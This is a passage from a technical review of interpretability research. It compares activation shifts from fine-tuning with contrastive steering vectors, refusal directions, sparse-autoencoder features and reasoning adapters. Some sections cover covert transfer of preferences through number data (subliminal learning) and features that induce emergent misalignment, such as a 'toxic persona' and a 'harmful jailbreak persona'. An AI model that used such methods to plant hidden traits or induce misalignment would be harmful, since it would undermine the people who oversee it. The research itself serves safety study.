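Even with the same data, the shift depends on the training method. Plain gradient descent reached a loss about as low as Adam's, but it didn't move the student along the teacher vector or transfer the preference. Blank and colleagues attribute this to a small fraction of adapter weights whose very large gradients dominate the updates unless the optimiser rescales them. Full fine-tuning also didn't transfer the preference in any of three models.

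#### When the shift doesn't match

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found a case where the behaviour transfers but the activation shift doesn't match the contrastive vector. They used Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and computed the cat vector by subtracting the average activation over 55 animals from the activation on "Tell me about cat". Some teachers had a cat-loving system prompt, while others had the cat vector added to their activations.

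In students of steered teachers, the activation shift closely matched the cat vector, and the match peaked sharply at the layer where the researchers had steered the teacher. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak at any layer, although they acquired the preference at least as well.

The two papers seem to disagree about prompted teachers because their contrastive vectors measure different things. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt that produced the data, while Hadley and Gultepe measured the effect of asking about cats instead of other animals. A student could reproduce the effect of a cat-loving prompt without moving along a direction for questions about cats.

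Hadley and Gultepe also trained a bias vector directly on the numbers from prompted teachers. It didn't reliably transfer the preference, while one trained on numbers from steered teachers worked better than the full adapter. They conclude that no single vector captures the prompt's effect well enough. This is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' finding that a fixed student vector did work. But the two studies used different models and interventions. The settings that Blank and colleagues list for Qwen add the vector at every layer, while Hadley and Gultepe's trained bias vectors acted at only one.

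Hadley and Gultepe also directly compared contrast with training. They ran numbers from steered teachers and ordinary numbers through the original model and took the difference between the average activations. This difference had no detectable correlation with the vector that had steered the teacher. The average gradient on the steered teachers' numbers did correlate with that vector, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. Steering Gemma with that gradient also raised its preference for the right animal.

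So a dataset can push training in a direction that contrasting activations on the same dataset doesn't find. Lists of numbers apparently don't make the model represent cats, so the cat direction doesn't show up in its activations. But the gradient favors changes that make those numbers more probable, and moving along the cat vector makes them more probable because the teacher produced them that way.

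### Shifts on unrelated text

A shift measured on the training prompts might not appear elsewhere. A single linear layer shows when it should. Let h = Wx, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h on a training example with input x₁. One gradient step changes W by −η g x₁ᵀ. On any other text, with input x₂, the activation therefore changes by

−η (x₁ᵀx₂) g

The activation shift has the same direction on any text as on the training example, and only its size depends on the text. If all inputs share a large common component, training on one topic will shift activations in nearly the same direction on every topic.

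In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found such shifts in models trained on narrow data. They examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned to state false facts, give harmful advice, express a love of cats or withhold a secret word. For each model, they averaged the shift at the middle layer over 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, separately for each of the first five tokens.

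Adding this shift to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its training data, even when the prompt asked for something else. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks. An AI agent given such outputs and the vocabulary tokens read from the shifts identified the broad training objective for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%.

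Minder and colleagues tested the shift's effect by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the original model's component. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. It lowered the loss on unrelated text in two of them and raised it slightly in the third, but by no more than control directions did. Each control direction was the difference between two randomly chosen activations from the original model. This is a stricter control than random vectors, which may barely affect later layers.

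Minder and colleagues interpret the shift as overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing cake on every input, because the data contains no unrelated text on which doing so would raise the loss. Adding even one unrelated sample for every ten training samples substantially weakened the traces, though it also made the Llama model learn the false facts less well. Chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no detectable traces.

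These shifts probably reflect the topic of the training data to a large extent, as well as the behaviour. In the financial model, for example, the shift makes the model write about stocks as well as recommend taking risks, but a mean difference between aligned and misaligned answers to general questions would not be expected to include stocks. If the topic and the behaviour contribute perpendicular parts of equal length, the shift's cosine with a perfect behaviour vector can't exceed 0.71. A low cosine may therefore mean only that the training data were narrow.

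### Projecting a shift onto trait vectors

One way to ignore the topic is to measure only how far the shift goes along a vector for the trait of interest:

vᵀΔ / ‖v‖

Unlike the cosine, this projection doesn't fall when Δ also contains unrelated parts. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses directions for character traits to monitor and control those traits, including during fine-tuning.

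Projections would be especially useful if fine-tuning for a trait simply moved activations along that trait's vector. This idea has a consequence that one can check from behaviour alone. Suppose training for trait A adds a multiple of v_A, and the expression of trait B rises with the projection onto v_B. With vectors of equal length, the effect of training A on trait B is then proportional to

v_Aᵀ v_B

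This product stays the same when A and B swap places, so training for power-seeking should affect honesty as much as training for honesty affects power-seeking.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured such side effects for 24 traits in three models. After supervised fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of a trait, the side effects were far from symmetric, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 between effects and the predictions from their mirror images. The correlation was 0.56 with reinforcement learning.

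Shifts of different lengths would lower these correlations without refuting the idea. A more basic reason for asymmetry is that the vector that produces a trait need not be the one that best predicts its expression, just as an adapter's output direction can be a poor detector. If training for trait A adds d_A to the activations, and m_B is the direction that predicts expression of trait B, then the effect of training for A on B is m_Bᵀd_A. This need not equal m_Aᵀd_B, the effect of training for B on A.

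Hunter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changes models in characteristic ways, whatever trait it targets. They call this drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, it moves the model's behaviour back towards that of the base model. If the activations drift too, they could shift along a trait vector without any training for that trait. Projections onto trait vectors therefore need a control like the neutral-number student, whose training has the same format and length but a different target.

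### One gradient step towards refusal

For refusal, one paper measured the shift from a single training step. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* used OLMo-2 1B Instruct, a chat model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048. For each harmful prompt, the procedure was:

1. Choose a target answer and compute the loss on its first token only.
2. Update all the weights with one gradient step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.
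3. Measure how the activation at the end of the prompt has changed, then restore the weights.

One small gradient step changes an activation by approximately −η K Kᵀ g, where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, and K contains the activation's derivatives with respect to the weights. In a single linear layer, K Kᵀ only rescales g, but in a deep network it also changes the direction of g. Measuring the activation change directly accounts for this.

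The researcher stacked the activation changes for all prompts in a dataset and found their main axis. At layer 7, averaged over seven datasets, this axis had an absolute cosine of 0.56 with the mean-difference refusal direction. That is about 25 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors, but 69% of the axis's squared length lies outside the refusal direction. The axis was nearly parallel to the average change, with a cosine of 0.96, so the activations for different prompts mostly shifted in the same direction.

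The change had opposite signs for refusals and for other target answers, and refusals were the ones that moved activations towards the refusal direction. At the final layer, this follows almost directly from the loss. Let u_k be the output vector of token k and p_k its predicted probability. The step moves the final activation along

u_target − Σ p_k u_k

Suppose refusals start with "I", and the model gives "I" probability q. The coefficient of that token's vector is 1 − q if the target is "I" and −q for any other target. Any answer that starts differently therefore pushes against "I", whether it is harmful or just a random word.

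The 0.56 is the more informative result, because the loss doesn't guarantee that the same axis, eight layers earlier, will resemble a difference between two kinds of prompt. Comparing the axis with a mean difference for an unrelated property would show how much of the 0.56 is specific to refusal.

The wording of the training data seems to affect how close refusal comes to being a single direction. The paper measures this closeness with the stable rank, the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by the squared length along their main axis. It equals 1 if all the vectors lie on one line. For the choice of first token, it is 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is also 1 when every refusal starts with the same token. In a separate experiment, the researcher fine-tuned the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different first words for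 the refusals. More varied first words gave the activations a higher stable rank, so a single mean-difference vector described them less completely.

### Refusal directions after different post-training

If refusal training moved every model along the same existing direction, different training methods should produce similar refusal directions. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways:

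- Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, including refusals.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds an explanation of why the request is safe or harmful before the answer.
- ORPO, a form of preference optimisation, uses a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt.

They then computed a mean-difference direction at each layer of each model, from the same 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

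In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than to the reasoning method's. In Gemma, all three directions partly reconverged in layers 13 to 21, after which the cosine between the supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only those two directions reconverged, and in Llama the effect was weakest.

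Noise from the choice of prompts can't easily explain the differences. When Nguyen, Dras and Naseem recomputed the directions from resampled prompts, the cosines stayed above 0.9, apart from values of 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models. The resamples share many prompts, so these figures are somewhat too high. The comparison also lacks repeated training runs, which is a larger gap because two runs of supervised fine-tuning might also end up with different refusal directions.

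ORPO's training set also differed from the others, since it contained only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe answer. This makes ORPO's similarity to supervised fine-tuning more striking. The reasoning method's direction may differ partly because the model writes something different right after the prompt. If the activations come from the end of the prompt, as they usually do for refusal directions, most models are about to write a refusal at that point, while Gemma's reasoning version is about to start its explanation. This can't fully explain the difference, because Llama's reasoning version often refused direct requests without a visible explanation, and its direction differed too.

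OLMo's developers released the model after supervised fine-tuning and after each later stage of preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* reports that the refusal directions at all these stages were very similar to the final one. Later training may mostly keep a refusal direction once a model has one, whereas separate runs from a base model can produce different ones. The two papers used different models and data, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

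### Contrastive vectors computed after training

All these refusal directions come from trained models, except those of the base versions. This creates the same risk of circularity as with a single adapter when one compares them with what training did. Let Δ₊ and Δ₋ be the average shifts on harmful and harmless prompts. The mean difference in the trained model is then

v_trained = v_original + (Δ₊ − Δ₋)

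A shift that is the same on all text cancels out, so the constant traces that Minder and colleagues found would not affect v_trained. Any part of the shift that differs between the two sets of prompts is added to v_trained. If v_original and Δ₊ − Δ₋ are perpendicular and equally long, v_trained has a cosine of 0.71 with Δ₊ − Δ₋. This could be mistaken for strong agreement between contrast and training, even though the original model's vector has no overlap with the shift.

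The results of Nguyen, Dras and Naseem suggest that this problem occurs in practice. The refusal directions moved away from the base model's, which requires Δ₊ − Δ₋ to be large enough to rotate them.

The cosine of 0.56 in OLMo has a related problem. Both the refusal direction and the simulated training steps come from a model that had already learned to refuse. Its later layers probably respond to the refusal direction, so gradients for refusing or complying should lie partly along it, however it formed. The paper argues that the simulated steps explain the refusal direction, but they show only what further training would do. One could test the paper's claim by computing the steps in OLMo's base version and comparing them with the direction that appears after supervised fine-tuning.

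Blank and colleagues avoided the circularity by computing the contrastive vector in the original model, though that vector may describe the trained behaviour less well. Reporting its cosine with the shift alongside v_trained's cosine with the shift would show how much of the agreement existed before training.

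## Comparisons with sparse-autoencoder features and vocabulary readings

To compare a trained direction with a mean difference or a probe, a researcher must guess what training changed, then choose texts that differ in that respect. Two other methods don't need this guess. One looks for the trained direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The other, the logit lens, multiplies the direction by the output matrix that turns final activations into a score for each word.

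### How the two readings work

The dictionary reading computes the cosine between a trained vector s and each feature's direction dᵢ. The logit lens takes the row u_v of the output matrix for each token v and computes

u_vᵀ s

This is how much adding s would raise the logit of token v if s reached the output unchanged. The estimate is nearly exact at the last layer, because only a normalisation step follows. At earlier layers, it leaves out the effects of s on later layers.

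Both readings report the best matches among many candidates, which raises the chance level. The largest cosine between a fixed vector and N random ones in d dimensions is slightly below

√(2 ln N / d)

Among 131,072 random vectors of width 5,120, the closest match to a given direction would have a cosine of about 0.06. Soligo and colleagues found a cosine of 0.04 between an adapter and a mean difference, so a dictionary of random vectors would probably contain a closer match to the adapter than the mean difference is.

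A dictionary also has two vectors for each feature. The decoder vector is the feature's direction dᵢ, and the encoder vector eᵢ sets its strength:

fᵢ(h) = max(0, eᵢᵀh + βᵢ)

where βᵢ is a learned constant. So eᵢ reads from activations, as a probe does, while dᵢ writes to them. The two differ when features overlap. Take two features with

d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6)

To measure each feature without interference from the other, the encoder needs

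e₁ = (1, −1.33) and e₂ = (0, 1.67)

Suppose training finds exactly s = d₂. Adding s doesn't activate feature 1, because e₁ᵀs = 0, even though the cosine between s and d₁ is 0.8. An adapter's output direction is added to activations, as decoder vectors are, so it should be compared with decoder vectors. But a high cosine with one decoder vector may only reflect that vector's overlap with another feature's decoder vector.

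### One vector for detection and steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared trained vectors, extracted vectors and autoencoder features on 500 concepts, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder features. For each concept they used 72 answers that contain it and 72 that don't.

The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The steering score combines a judge model's ratings of the concept's presence, the answer's relevance and its fluency, and ranges from 0 to 2. For autoencoder features, the encoder vector is used for detection and the decoder vector for steering. The table gives averages over the four layers.

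| Direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained bias vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting scored 0.894 on steering and LoRA 0.615, so only ReFT-r1 came close to ordinary fine-tuning.

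ReFT-r1, the mean difference and the probe detect concepts equally well, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. Choosing the autoencoder feature that detects best, instead of the one with the right label, greatly improves detection but not steering. Detection is fairly easy here, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

The trained bias vector's very low steering score is probably due more to its length than its direction. The vector was trained to be added once, at its natural length. In the steering test, Wu and colleagues multiplied it by a chosen factor and by its largest detection score, which could make its length very different from the one used in training. The bias vectors that Bao and colleagues later trained in the same two models steered far better.

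#### Why sharing a vector could bring the methods together

ReFT-r1 trains a single vector w. At each step it finds the k tokens whose activations match w best. If h̄ is the average of those activations and the matches are positive, it changes every activation in the text to

h′ = h + (wᵀh̄) w

Let G be the sum of the loss gradients over all tokens. With the choice of the k tokens held fixed, the gradient with respect to w is

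(wᵀh̄) G + (wᵀG) h̄

A bias vector or an adapter's output direction receives only the first kind of term, but in ReFT-r1 a single vector, w, receives both. If pushing along w lowers the loss, wᵀG is negative, and gradient descent turns w towards h̄. The loss also penalises positive matches with all the other tokens, which turns w away from their activations. Training therefore includes something like a contrast between the tokens that best express the concept and the rest.

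This should bring w closer to a mean difference than an ordinary bias vector is, but the prediction remains untested because the benchmark compares scores rather than angles. The detection scores are weak evidence for it, since the bias vector reached 0.912 without being trained to detect. By contrast, the adapters of Hsu and colleagues detected poorly, perhaps because they involved a different kind of concept. A vector that makes a model write about a bridge may well match activations on text about bridges.

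Another experiment suggests that ReFT-r1 vectors are quite repeatable. Wu and colleagues trained vectors for thousands of concepts in both models, then fitted a linear map with a constant term from the smaller model's vectors to the larger model's. For concepts not used to fit the map, the mapped vectors scored 0.541 on steering in the larger model, compared with 0.630 for vectors trained there. Such a map can't predict noise specific to one training run, so most of what makes these vectors effective must be systematic.

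### Decomposing and cleaning steering vectors

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) gives two reasons why it is misleading to interpret a steering vector by feeding it into the autoencoder as if it were an activation and seeing which features become active. The vector lies outside the range of inputs that the autoencoder learned to reconstruct. It may also work partly by pushing against some features, but the encoder can't give a feature a negative strength.

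Encoding real activations and subtracting afterwards reduces both problems. For a trained vector s, one can compute

fᵢ(h + s) − fᵢ(h)

and average it over many activations h. The difference can be negative, and the encoder receives ordinary inputs as long as s isn't too long. For a mean difference, one subtracts the average feature strengths on the two sets of text.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use the same order of operations to clean steering vectors. They encode every activation and keep only the k features whose average strengths differ most between the two classes. They rebuild the activations from those features, add back what the autoencoder failed to capture, and compute the mean difference or probe from the result.

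The tests covered six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 prompts for each. The table shows the rise, in percentage points, in the share of answers that show the desired behaviour, averaged over the six behaviours.

| Vector | No cleaning | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
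| Probe | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that cleaning generally helps, but they compare the best of four cleaned vectors for each behaviour with a single uncleaned one. At any fixed k, cleaning makes probes worse on average and improves the mean difference by at most 4 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise with 300 prompts. Removing irrelevant features doesn't seem to improve steering much, even if mean differences contain many of them, as their low cosines with trained vectors might suggest.

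One can also avoid decomposition by training an adapter that can act only through features. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Anatomy of Alignment* for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At each token, the adapter selects a few features and strengthens or weakens them by adding a combination of their decoder vectors to the activation. Allowing negative strengths made the adapter sparser and more effective, which fits Mayne and colleagues' second reason.

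The adapter relied mainly on features for style and formatting. In the 2B model, switching off its changes to style features raised the preference loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off its changes to features for honesty, safety and ethics raised it only to 2.63. So the obvious feature to choose for "better answers" may have little to do with what preference training teaches.

But this adapter changed an average of 58 to 95 features per token, so it is far from a one-direction adapter. Ferrao and colleagues found that a fixed steering vector couldn't reduce the preference loss enough. Restricting the adapter to changing features may also cause damage. The 9B model's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 76% to 0%, while an ordinary full fine-tune scored 78%. An unrestricted adapter might therefore learn a different solution.

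### Persona features in misaligned models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues picked their ten misalignment features in GPT-4o from the 1,000 whose activation rose most after fine-tuning. The ten ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by that increase.

These ten features have an average rank of 229. The average would be about 500 if rank within the top 1,000 were unrelated to effectiveness. Features that increased more are therefore more likely to be effective, but the nine that increased most are not among the ten. The most effective was the "toxic persona" feature, at rank 10. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

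Wang and colleagues interpreted each feature using the texts that activate it most and its top tokens under the logit lens. The two methods agree on a feature that is active on scathing reviews, since its top tokens include "miserable", "pathetic" and "dreadful". But the top tokens of a feature for sarcastic bad advice are "align", "Spe", "preferably" and "mission", which don't suggest sarcasm. The logit lens can therefore fail to show what a direction represents even when that direction strongly affects behaviour, presumably because later layers transform it before it reaches the output.

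Fine-tuning GPT-4o on obviously wrong advice mostly increased the activation of features for sarcasm and satire, while subtly wrong advice increased that of a feature for understatement. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on bad advice thus seems to move GPT-4o along a mixture of features that depends on the training data.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field. This comparison removes features that increase only because of the topic. Even so, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no apparent connection to misalignment. Many of them concerned the structure of prompts and conversations.

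They selected about 30 features per model whose descriptions did suggest a connection, and about a fifth of these caused misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. How much a feature had increased didn't predict how well it steered.

As a control, three of the models were each steered with 50 random features from the same lists. At the best strength that kept answers coherent, these features caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. Most of the activation shift from fine-tuning is therefore along features that don't individually produce misalignment. This is a likely reason that activation shifts have low cosines with contrastive misalignment vectors.

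A feature that can produce misalignment also isn't necessarily one that fine-tuning uses. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, Vetter and colleagues found that subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment didn't reliably restore good behaviour in the fine-tuned models. Subtracting other features worked much better, and subtracting one of them in Gemma 2 9B reduced misalignment to nearly 1%.

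### Bias vectors trained for mathematics

Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a bias vector at each layer and interpreted the results with the logit lens. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on problems from the same set.

| Model | Untrained | Bias vectors | Rank-four LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
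| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

Sinii and colleagues take these gains as evidence that the models could already reason and that the vectors only amplify this ability. But some of the improvement probably comes from better formatting, because an answer earns the reward only if it appears inside a particular box command. A model that rarely uses the command will score close to zero however well it reasons.

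For the logit lens comparison, OpenAI's o3 model sorted the 50 tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into topics. At layer 2, the topics were programming terms and names of people and places. At layer 17 they included correctness and precision, and at layer 30 they included connecting words such as "because" and "therefore". The paper suggests that the model checks its steps in the middle layers and links them near the end.

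The layer-30 reading is plausible because few layers follow it. The other readings are much weaker evidence. Any vector has 50 nearest tokens, and a language model prompted to find topics among them will usually find some. Running random vectors through the same procedure would be an easy control. Sinii and colleagues also acknowledge that later layers may change the signal.

The follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, checked logit-lens readings against the model's behaviour. A single vector trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning. The token closest to the vector was "To", with a cosine of 0.37, about five times the largest value expected by chance for a vocabulary of this size. The vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the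 end of each prompt, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement in accuracy.

One vector provides more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and most of its effect comes from one opening word. A mean difference between good and bad reasoning, averaged over all tokens, would hardly reflect the first word, so it could easily be nearly perpendicular to this vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effect was smaller and the vocabulary reading was less clear. The vector's highest cosine with any token was 0.12, compared with about 0.07 expected by chance, and it mostly promoted "Step" as the first word.

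In Qwen, the vector at the second-to-last layer acts partly on the output directly and partly through the last layer's MLP, with little effect on which tokens the model attends to. Besides "To", it promotes words that continue the work, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and symbols that begin a code comment or a new line. Sinii and colleagues identified these tokens from the change in the model's predictions, which includes the last layer's response to the vector. The logit lens would leave out that response.

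They also followed each vector's effect through the later layers. At the next layer, the resulting shift usually had an average cosine of 0.3 to 0.6 with the vector trained separately there. Ten layers later, its cosine with the vector trained there was below 0.2. All the vectors started from zero, so a shared random start can't explain the agreement between neighbours. For this task, separate training runs find related directions at neighbouring layers, but an early vector's effect doesn't simply become the vector trained many layers later.

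### Rank-one adapters for reasoning

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) applied an autoencoder directly to adapters in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They trained rank-one adapters on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek R1. The adapters achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.0%, compared with 92.2% for full fine-tuning.

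Ward and colleagues looked for the tokens where the multiplier aᵀx was largest for each of the model's 448 adapters. One adapter was consistently active on "Wait", a word that reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step. A language model judged 22% of the adapters to have a single clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary MLP neurons. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 multipliers together, and 62% of its features had a clear meaning.

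These features depend on the adapters' input directions, so they don't show what the adapters write. When Ward and colleagues tried steering with the adapters' directions, the results were inconclusive. They needed strengths more than 50 times the normal level to see an effect, and the model then tended to output "Wait" and backtrack. Steering this strong could disturb the model in many ways, so this is weak evidence about the directions' normal role.

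The adapters with the strongest average effect were on the MLP's gate matrices. A gate matrix writes to the MLP's internal activations, not to the residual stream, so its output direction can't be compared with residual-stream features.

Very few studies seem to directly compare a rank-one adapter's output direction, b, with dictionary features. The persona studies measure how fine-tuning changes feature strengths, Ward and colleagues build a new dictionary from the adapters' multipliers, and Ferrao and colleagues restrict the adapter to existing features. None of these studies reports the cosine between a freely trained b and the decoder vectors at the same layer.

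The materials for such a test already exist. Vetter and colleagues used public dictionaries of 131,072 features for layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A rank-one adapter on the last MLP matrix of one of those layers would write directly into the space that the dictionary describes. The best match would need a cosine similarity above about 0.07 to beat chance. To test whether the overlap contributes to misalignment, one could then remove the best-matching features from b and compare the drop in misalignment with the drop from removing equally large random components.
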